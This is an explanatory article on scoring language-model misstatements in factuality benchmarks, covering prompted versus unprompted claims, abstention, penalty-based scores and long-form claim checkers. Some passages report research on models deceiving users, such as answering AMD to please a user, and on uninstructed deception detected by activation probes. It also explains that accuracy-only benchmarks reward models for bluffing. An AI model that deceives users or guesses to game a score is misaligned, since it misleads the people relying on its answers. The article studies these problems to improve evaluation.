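# Scoring unprompted and prompted misstatements in evaluations of language model overconfidence

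## What makes a misstatement unprompted?

Language models sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones. Researchers measure this with benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave). Some of the falsehoods answer the user's question, while others are additions the user didn't ask for. Both kinds can appear in the same sentence, and evaluations differ on whether to count them together.

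Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The model replies that it was completed in 1889 and remained the world's tallest structure until 1950. The date is right, but the added claim is wrong because the Chrysler Building in New York overtook the tower in 1930.

A *claim* is a statement in a reply that someone could check. This reply contains at least two, and a grader who splits finely would find three: that builders finished the tower in 1889, that it became the tallest structure in the world, and that it kept the record until 1950. The count affects the error rate, since one false claim in two is 50% and one in three is 33%. Claims can also go beyond names and dates. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a language model to break a reply into checkable pieces, and the prompt also lists reasoning steps, calculations and statements of cause.

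A misstatement is a false claim. It is *prompted* if the request asked for that fact and *unprompted* if it did not. Suppose a user asks when a structure was finished, and the model adds the false claim that it held a record until 1950. That claim is an unprompted misstatement, whereas a wrong completion date, such as "1899", would be a prompted one. A misstatement is *induced* if it follows a push from the prompt, such as a false premise, an instruction to mislead or pressure to agree. An induced misstatement can also be unprompted. If the user had written "I know it held the record until 1950, but when did they finish it?" and the model had repeated the 1950 date, the prompt would have induced the error without asking for that fact.

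"False" here means false about the world, a narrower idea than the popular term "hallucination". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination, and propose to reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. One of their examples is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which, after the 2024 Paris games, names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The model has not hallucinated by their definition, but its answer is still a misstatement because the city is wrong.

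*Abstention* is a reply that declines to give a specific answer, such as "I don't know". It can also come with or without a request. *BeHonest*, a benchmark of honesty (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), counted only the refusals that a model gave without an instruction to refuse when unsure. A model can abstain from added facts by leaving them out. For example, a model with shaky knowledge of height records could have omitted them from its reply about the Eiffel Tower, and nobody would have noticed.

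*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are true. *Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds accuracy, as when only 60% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true. Because overconfidence is a property of many claims taken together, one flat error about the Eiffel Tower cannot establish it, though a reader of that reply has no reason to trust the second half less than the first. Some graders take the model's expressed confidence into account when they label a claim. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, two annotators marked a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, and marked a wrong answer as an error if the model voiced doubt about it. Their chance-corrected agreement score was at least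 0.94 out of 1 for each of 17 models. The resulting count of hallucinations is closer to a measure of overconfidence than a count of all wrong answers would be.

### Where evaluations draw the line

The most literal place to draw the line between prompted and unprompted misstatements is within a single reply, between the answer and the surrounding text. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) grades replies to questions about current knowledge in two modes. In Relaxed mode, credit depends mainly on whether the primary answer is correct. In Strict mode, a reply gets no credit if any claim in it is false. The Eiffel Tower reply would pass in Relaxed mode and fail in Strict mode. The annotation protocol in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes an almost identical case, in which a correct core answer comes with a false founding date.

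Other evaluations leave the reply whole and compare kinds of request. HalluLens has one task made of short factual questions and another that calls for long-form content, both drawing on Wikipedia. A researcher can compare a model's error rates on the two tasks, labelling every claim by the task it came from. This method saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to decide what the user wanted for each claim, but it is crude. The 1950 error would be labelled prompted because it came in reply to a short question, although the user never asked about records.

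Red teams usually draw the line differently, calling a falsehood "unprompted" when nothing in the prompt told or tempted the model to produce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines user deception as "Unprompted intentional deception of human users" and measures obedience to instructions to deceive separately. Because this definition requires intent, an innocent mistake about the Chrysler Building would not qualify, even if the model volunteered the claim. A deliberate lie would qualify even if the user had asked directly for the fact in question.

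Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, separate "incentivizing" prompts, which give the model an objective that a lie would serve, from "benign" ones, which do not. They illustrate deception with a hypothetical model that is asked which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. It correctly answers Intel when the question stands alone, but answers AMD when the user first mentions having always been a loyal AMD user. A model that hallucinated would say AMD both times, and a model that guessed would vary without a pattern. The example fits their scheme a little awkwardly, because the remark about loyalty is a nudge, and elsewhere they class tests that put user preferences into the prompt as incentivizing. Their experiments, on 16 models, avoid this problem by using logic puzzles about which of several invented people can contact each other, with no social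 cue.

The boundary is just as unclear in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), where "spontaneous" means uninstructed but every spontaneous scenario still contains an incentive to deceive. Whether to attribute the resulting falsehoods to the model or to the prompt is partly a matter of judgment, so readers who see "spontaneous" in a results table need to know what the scenarios contained. The distinction does seem to reflect a real difference in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the only model Luikham studied. A classifier that read the model's internal activations and was trained on instructed deception detected only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications, while one trained on uninstructed deception detected all of the instructed ones.

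One error can therefore change sides depending on which line the evaluator has in mind:

| Exchange | Answer or addition? | Single question or open request? | Own initiative or pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the completion date; the model says 1899 | Answer, so prompted | Single question, so prompted | Own initiative, so "unprompted" |
| The user asks for the date; the model says 1889 and adds the 1950 record | Addition, so unprompted | Single question, so prompted | Own initiative, so "unprompted" |
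| The user asks for a description of the tower; the model includes the 1950 record | No clear ruling | Open request, so unprompted | Own initiative, so "unprompted" |
| The user asserts the 1950 record while asking for the date; the model repeats it | Addition, so unprompted | Single question, so prompted | Pressure, so induced |

The top row is the most likely to mislead, because a wrong answer to a plain question is the standard example of a prompted misstatement, but a red team could fairly describe the same answer as an unprompted error.

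### Hard cases

The blank in the third row reflects a general problem with open requests. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) begins by contrasting the question "When was Einstein born?" with a request to write about Einstein's life. A user who types "tell me about Einstein" has named a topic but requested no particular fact. Taken literally, the definition makes every claim in the reply unprompted. That seems right for an anecdote about Einstein's violin but wrong for his year of birth, which almost any short biography would include. A grader could ask whether the reply would be incomplete without the claim, but a physicist and a schoolteacher would sort the claims differently because they want different things from a page on Einstein.

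All open requests let the model choose which facts to state, so it can keep to those it is more likely to get right. When a user asks for a birth date, the model can only answer or abstain. This is a reason to report claims from open requests as a separate category, rather than grouping them with unrequested claims added to a direct answer.

Length does not determine whether a misstatement is unprompted. The long requests that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used in their experiment are less open than the Einstein example suggests, because each one lists five facts. The request about the Punic Wars asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers also put each of the five to the model as a separate question. Since the user has asked for all five, an error on any of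 them is a prompted misstatement, even in the middle of a long paragraph. The judge model, a second language model that grades the answers, gives one mark for each listed fact, so a further claim about some Roman general would get no mark of its own. The experiment compares requested facts in two settings and does not directly measure volunteered ones.

Reasons are harder to classify as prompted or unprompted. If a user asks only for the tower's date, the model might say it dates from 1889 because work began in 1879 and took ten years. The date is correct, but the reason is false because work began in 1887. The reason is an addition, since the user didn't ask for an explanation, but a user who wants to check the answer will rely on it. If the user had written "explain", the reason would be prompted. If the evaluator's standing instructions tell the model to reason step by step, the evaluator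 has asked for the reasoning even though the user hasn't. Reasons are also hard to count. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues point to earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model that has made one false claim produces more of them to justify it. A grader can count the result as one mistake with consequences or as several mistakes, and the totals will differ considerably.

A user's question may also rest on a false premise. Vu and colleagues include the question of which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open. Djokovic did not play, because the authorities refused him entry over his vaccination status, and a reply earns credit only if it points out the false premise. The model must therefore make a correction that the user never requested. Suppose it does so and adds that officials stopped Djokovic at Sydney airport, when it was Melbourne. The airport detail could count as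 part of the required correction or as an extra. Published grading instructions do not settle which it is. Under those in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), an explanation with only minor errors can still score four out of five. Those in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) allow additional details only if they are accurate.

The reverse mistake, in which the model says that a user's true premise is false, is easier to classify. The user didn't ask whether the premise was true, so the false correction is an unprompted misstatement. It is also harmful, because it can persuade the user to give up a true belief. However, evaluators sometimes instruct models to check the premise before answering, as Vu and colleagues did in some of their tests. A false correction that follows such an instruction is arguably prompted.

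That leaves three cases without a natural answer: the individual facts in a reply to an open request, the reasons behind an answer, and the details inside a correction. A grader can handle each with a rule, and several rules would be defensible. Deciding case by case after reading the reply is unsafe, because a false detail is more likely than a true one to look like overreach rather than part of the answer, so the truth of a claim would affect its label.

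Misclassifying unprompted claims can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose a model adds 100 claims that nobody requested, and 10 of them are false. Its error rate on unprompted claims is 10%. If a grader accidentally counts 50 of the 90 true additions as part of the requested answer, only 50 unprompted claims remain, 10 of them false, and the measured rate doubles to 20%. Labelling every claim as requested or not before anyone checks whether it is true removes this bias.

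A written rule also lets graders agree. Two *FreshLLMs* researchers independently graded 100 answers under their written protocol and agreed on 99% of them in Relaxed mode and 96% in Strict. This shows that the graders could apply the rule, but not that the rule put the line in the right place. Another team with an equally clear rule could agree as often and report a different error rate for the same replies.

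## How are wrong answers to direct questions scored?

Wrong answers to direct questions are the easiest misstatements to count, because the question specifies which fact the model had to supply. Short-form tests consist of single questions with one short, checkable answer each, so a wrong answer is always a prompted misstatement. It is harder to decide how to score questions the model declines to answer, and how many right answers a wrong one should cancel.

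### Grades and measures

SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, set the pattern for current tests. Each of its 4,326 questions has a single indisputable answer, and the team looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. One question is in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A judge model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted, the last of which is for abstentions. Without that grade, a model that said "I don't know" about Santa Anna would get the same mark as one that made up a pair of dates.

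Recent system cards use a newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. The model under test has no search tools. It is instructed to give "JUST the answer (no explanation)" and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Abstention on this test is therefore partly requested, unlike the refusals counted in the BeHonest benchmark.

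AA-Omniscience grades answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The reply "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

Some of the borderline rulings are debatable. In one sample reply, the respondent doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the judge model's instructions, this counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. The instructions are also inconsistent about extra precision. "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

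Evaluators compute several measures from these grades. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained replies, and N their total. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so p is zero there.

- Accuracy = c / N
- Accuracy among attempted questions = c / (c + p + i)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Wrong answers and abstentions lower accuracy equally. Accuracy among attempted questions leaves out abstentions, but a model could score 100% by answering only the question it was surest of. Wei and colleagues therefore also reported an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two measures. With no partial grades, it equals 2c / (N + c + i), where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers, and N the total number of questions. The F-score removes the exploit but still rewards a good deal of guessing. A guess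 raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 30% gains by guessing at anything it is more than 15% sure of.

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0.

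The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as the original paper does, as incorrect answers divided by all replies that were not fully correct. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, instead describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The item reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot both be shares of the same total. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions, which fits its reported net score of 13.

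A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. After an update, it correctly answers ten of the 30 questions it had abstained on, and its other responses stay the same. It now gives more right answers and no more wrong ones, but its rate has risen to 20 out of 40, or 50%. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

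### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On a test that counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and if it says "I don't know", it has no chance. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

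The post summarised a preprint with the same title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compared language models to students who bluff in an exam. In its hypothetical example, Model A always signals uncertainty correctly, and Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher accuracy, although its users would receive many more falsehoods.

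In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It traces the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these. The authors argue that this hasn't fully happened because developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give abstention no credit.

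They support the last point with a survey of ten influential benchmarks, of which only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user chats out of ten. The authors infer from its instructions that an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would earn 5 or 6.

### The confidence threshold

Their remedy starts from an old idea, negative marking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that gives its answer a probability q of being right can expect

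q − (1 − q) × L

points from answering. This is greater than zero only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t),

so an evaluator who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should charge t / (1 − t) points for each error. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. The AA-Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1 and hence a threshold of 0.5.

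The SimpleQA results for two models in OpenAI's blog post show how much the choice of measure matters. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The table applies each measure to these figures, with net scores per 100 questions, and adds a hypothetical model that never answers.

| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
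|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 46% | 24% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | 0% |
| Net score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Net score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but does far worse on both net scores. The two models tie when the penalty for an error is only about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. Anyone who thinks that 25 wrong answers do more harm than one right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini. But a model that never answers beats both at the thresholds used for the two net scores, so even GPT-5-thinking-mini answered too often by these standards.

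That last comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the models the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose what they call an *open rubric*, in which the question comes with its own scoring rule, such as a 3-point penalty for errors or, equivalently, 75% of the credit for abstaining. If there is no penalty, the rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess.

When the SimpleQA comparison was repeated without a stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When the question included the rule that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. The newer model's lower accuracy without the rule had come from abstaining, and o4-mini had no real advantage in knowledge.

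The same figures suggest that the caution was sensible. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right. Guessing at that rate helps on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but almost anywhere else the added errors would outweigh the gain.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule would lead a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the question did not state a scoring rule, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score under a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.43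 to 0.52. These figures imply that the check removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all four.

With open rubrics, the method improved the score at every penalty. The result at zero is weaker evidence because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely.

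### Objections

Real users hardly ever state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to follow a rule printed in an exam question and still state guesses as fact in conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, but they reply that a hidden penalty would require the model to guess how much harm an error would do, which varies a great deal. An invented meaning for an acronym is usually harmless, but an invented capacity limit for a lift might not be. Testing at several stated penalties at least shows whether a model can adjust its caution. It doesn't measure the separate ability to choose the right level of caution when no penalty is stated.

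Penalties also allow a model to rank well by not answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every AA-Omniscience question would have come fourth out of the 36 they tested, but they note that no model came close to this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which by the formula above would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%. A model that always abstained would still score zero, though more models would probably score above it. A better safeguard is to publish accuracy next to the net score, as Artificial Analysis does, because a model that never answers has an accuracy of zero.

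It is less clear that every benchmark should penalise errors. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks across the field, including those for coding. The two positions are compatible, since an open rubric can set the penalty at zero where failure does little harm.

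Another objection is that better models will solve the problem by knowing more. OpenAI replied that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Accuracy has risen considerably since then, which leaves fewer questions to bluff on, but models don't necessarily bluff less often on the questions that remain.

The three grades are also crude. A reply that begins "I would guess" is neither a flat assertion nor an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a good test would treat it separately. The biggest gap in their case is causal evidence. They show which models and methods each score would favour, and that the dominant scores reward guessing. They do not compare a model trained towards accuracy with one trained towards a score that penalises wrong answers. Their claim that scoring helps hallucination persist therefore depends on how closely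 developers follow these benchmarks. Developers probably do follow them closely, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure this.

### Current results

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about half of all questions incorrectly, and its net score was around −10.

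Scores have since risen a lot. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the benchmark, which is 57 on the scale used above. This was slightly below the older Mythos 5's score and above those of all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5, but also more incorrect ones because it abstained less often.

A model can give more correct answers and still get a lower score. Suppose the newer model answers ten questions on which the older one abstained, and gets four right and six wrong. Its accuracy rises, but its net score falls by two points. With a penalty of one point, extra answers raise the score only if more than half of them are right, so the small drop suggests that slightly fewer than half were. With a penalty of three points, the same ten answers would lower the score by 14 points, and with no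 penalty they would raise it.

The difference may also be due to chance, since Anthropic said it was within the error bars. The public set had 600 questions at the time, so sampling error alone could move a score like this by about five points in either direction. The evidence that Mythos 5.1 abstains less is clearer than the evidence that it is less reliable overall.

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's methodology page. The company removed questions from the original that had become too easy, along with the 600 public ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

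Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), leads version 1.1. At its maximum effort setting, it has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It was partially correct or abstained on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of its responses wrong among those that were not fully correct, is therefore around 57%.

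Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model with very little knowledge can therefore have a low hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI item, reported that Claude Fable 5, from an earlier generation of Claude, also ranked differently on the two measures, coming first on the net score but only 15th when Artificial Analysis ranked models by how rarely they hallucinated.

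Which of these models is most reliable depends on how the reader will use it. Accuracy is the right measure for someone who will check every answer, because they lose little from an error. Someone who will act on the answers without checking them needs a net score whose penalty matches the harm an error would cause. In the published net score, one error cancels one right answer, but anyone with the underlying grades can quickly recalculate it with a different penalty.

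The wider field has begun to move in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines nine benchmarks, and AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it. Within that 15%, accuracy still counts for twice as much as avoiding hallucination (10 percentage points versus 5).

### Claims that nobody requested

None of these measures covers what a model would have said without being asked. The AA-Omniscience prompt forbids explanation, which leaves little room for volunteered claims, though some still appear. One sample reply in the grading instructions gives the requested acronym, NAS, and adds that it stands for "Network of Action Situations". Under these instructions, the reply is correct because it contains the acronym, and the expansion doesn't affect the grade. SimpleQA lets models write more freely, but its grader also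 checks only for the requested fact and anything that contradicts it.

A low hallucination rate on such a test shows that a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, but it gives no direct evidence about whether the facts the model volunteers are accurate. If asked under the AA-Omniscience prompt when the Eiffel Tower was completed, a model would answer "1889" and earn full marks, and the grader would never see its false belief about the 1950 height record.

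## How are the claims in longer, open-ended replies scored?

A long-form test could catch the false claim about the tower's height record because its grader checks every claim in a reply instead of only one requested fact. The prompts are open requests, such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name, and one reply can contain dozens of claims. The scores usually count facts that any decent answer would include together with facts the model could have left out.

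### From a reply to a list of verdicts

The method grew out of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each reply into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked these against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the replies in which it didn't abstain. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

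Checking by hand cost about $4 per reply, so the researchers also built an automatic version. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the idea beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. They released it with a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which looks claims up on Google.

FActScore and SAFE tend to extract everything in a reply, including opinions and figures of speech. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, built a grader that skips what nobody could check. Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower is a marvel. It dates from 1889 and remained the world's tallest structure until 1950." Their method has five steps:

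1. Split the reply into claims. A language model goes through it sentence by sentence and writes out each claim so that it makes sense on its own, replacing "it" with "the Eiffel Tower".
2. Discard whatever nobody can check. Calling the tower a marvel is an opinion, so two claims remain. Advice and fiction would also go.
3. Look up each claim. The claim itself serves as a Google query, and the grader collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
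4. Label each claim. A language model reads the results and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. The 1889 date should pass and the 1950 record should fail.
5. Aggregate the labels. One of the two claims failed, so the *claim-level error rate*, the share of all checked claims that are false, is 50%.

The fourth step simplifies, because an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Annotators who labelled 320 claims by hand judged that the search results supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, so only about 6% of the claims in it had evidence against them. In another sample, the grader rejected a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period. An error rate from this kind of grader is therefore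 closer to an upper limit on the rate of misstatements than to a measurement of it.

Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the primary metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. But it is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that scoring an average reply, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, takes roughly 60 calls to models and search engines and about 100 seconds. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed steps with a trained agent that groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low and keeps the evidence for reuse. OpenAI has a judge model with web access look for errors.

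### What each score rewards

An error rate on its own has a loophole. As Min and colleagues acknowledged, a model can improve its FActScore by stating fewer facts. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore introduced F1@K, which also rewards coverage. Let C be the number of checked claims in a reply, S the number of supported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a complete reply should contain. Then

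- Precision P = S / C
- Recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is zero

Suppose two models answer the same open request and the grader labels every claim correctly. Reply A contains 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and reply B contains 40, of which 34 are true. If K is 20, reply A has a recall of 9/20, or 0.45, and its score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 / (0.9 + 0.45) = 0.60. Reply B has more than 20 true claims, so its recall is 1 and its score is 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.92. If K is 8, both replies have full recall, and A scores higher because its precision is higher.

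| Measure | Reply A (9 of 10 true) | Reply B (34 of 40 true) | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1 | 6 | A |
| Claim-level error rate | 10% | 15% | A |
| Contains any false claim | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | B |
| F1@K with K = 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | A |

Counting false claims favors short replies, and an empty reply would score best. The claim-level error rate does not penalize long replies if the added claims are accurate, but it also rewards padding. Adding ten obviously true claims to reply B would lower its error rate from 15% to 12% without removing any false ones.

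The *response-level error rate* is the share of replies that contain at least one false claim. It suits readers for whom any error spoils the reply, but a reply with six errors counts the same as a reply with one. The rate also rises as replies get longer, even if accuracy per claim stays the same. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 10% of ten-claim replies will contain an error, and about 33% of forty-claim replies will.

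F1@K can reward a model for adding claims that are probably false. As long as a reply has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K). As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. Reply A scores 0.60 when K is 20, so adding any claim with a better than 30% chance of being true would raise its score on average. Ten more claims, only four of them true, would raise its score to 0.65 and its number of false claims from one to seven. Once a reply has K supported claims, another claim raises the score on average only if it is at least about as likely to be true as the rest of the reply.

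The result therefore depends heavily on K, which nobody has a principled way to choose. In the example, A wins if K is 9 or less and B wins if it is 10 or more. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all tested models for each set of prompts, which came to 32 for LongFact and 11 for a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A model's score can then change because other models make more claims. Length had a large effect in their results. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per reply and scored 43.5 out of 100, while an earlier version wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. They attributed the difference to the shorter replies' lower recall.

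*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision next to the number of supported claims. That seems the better default, since readers can see both numbers and decide how much coverage matters to them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps a recall score but measures it against a list of facts relevant to the request, weighted by importance, so a biography loses more for omitting a core detail than a peripheral one. But the weights apply only to omissions, so a false claim about a minor detail lowers precision as much as a false date of birth.

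### Tests on real conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with the models allowed to browse the web. A judge model, also with web access, extracted claims from the replies and checked them for minor and major errors. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. That was 65% lower than the rate for its predecessor, o3, which implies about 13% for o3. The share of replies with at least one major error was 78% lower than o3's. For the faster gpt-5-main, the share of claims with errors was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower.

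The claim-level and response-level reductions aren't directly comparable, because the first includes minor errors and the second doesn't. Major errors may have fallen further than minor ones, or the remaining errors may have been concentrated in fewer replies. A model could also lower its response-level rate by saying less. Counting the correct claims per reply would reveal this, because the count would fall.

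Absolute error rates are less stable than these comparisons suggest. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, about a quarter of the original figure. A change in the prompts or the judge could explain the drop, so rates from different cards may not be comparable. Small error rates per claim also add up over a reply. The site reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its replies contained a major error.

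OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the judge. o3 first listed the factual claims in each reply that were relevant to the prompt, then used its browser to check them in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without browsing. o3 may have overlooked mistakes that it would make too, which would have narrowed the measured gap between the models.

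The restriction to relevant claims especially affects unprompted misstatements. If a model adds a falsehood unrelated to the request, the judge should leave it off the list, so it won't count as an error. FActScore has the opposite bias. Its annotators labelled off-topic facts "irrelevant" without checking them, but judging by the published totals, these facts stayed in the denominator and so counted against the system even if they were true. Without them, ChatGPT's score would have been about 65% instead of 58%.

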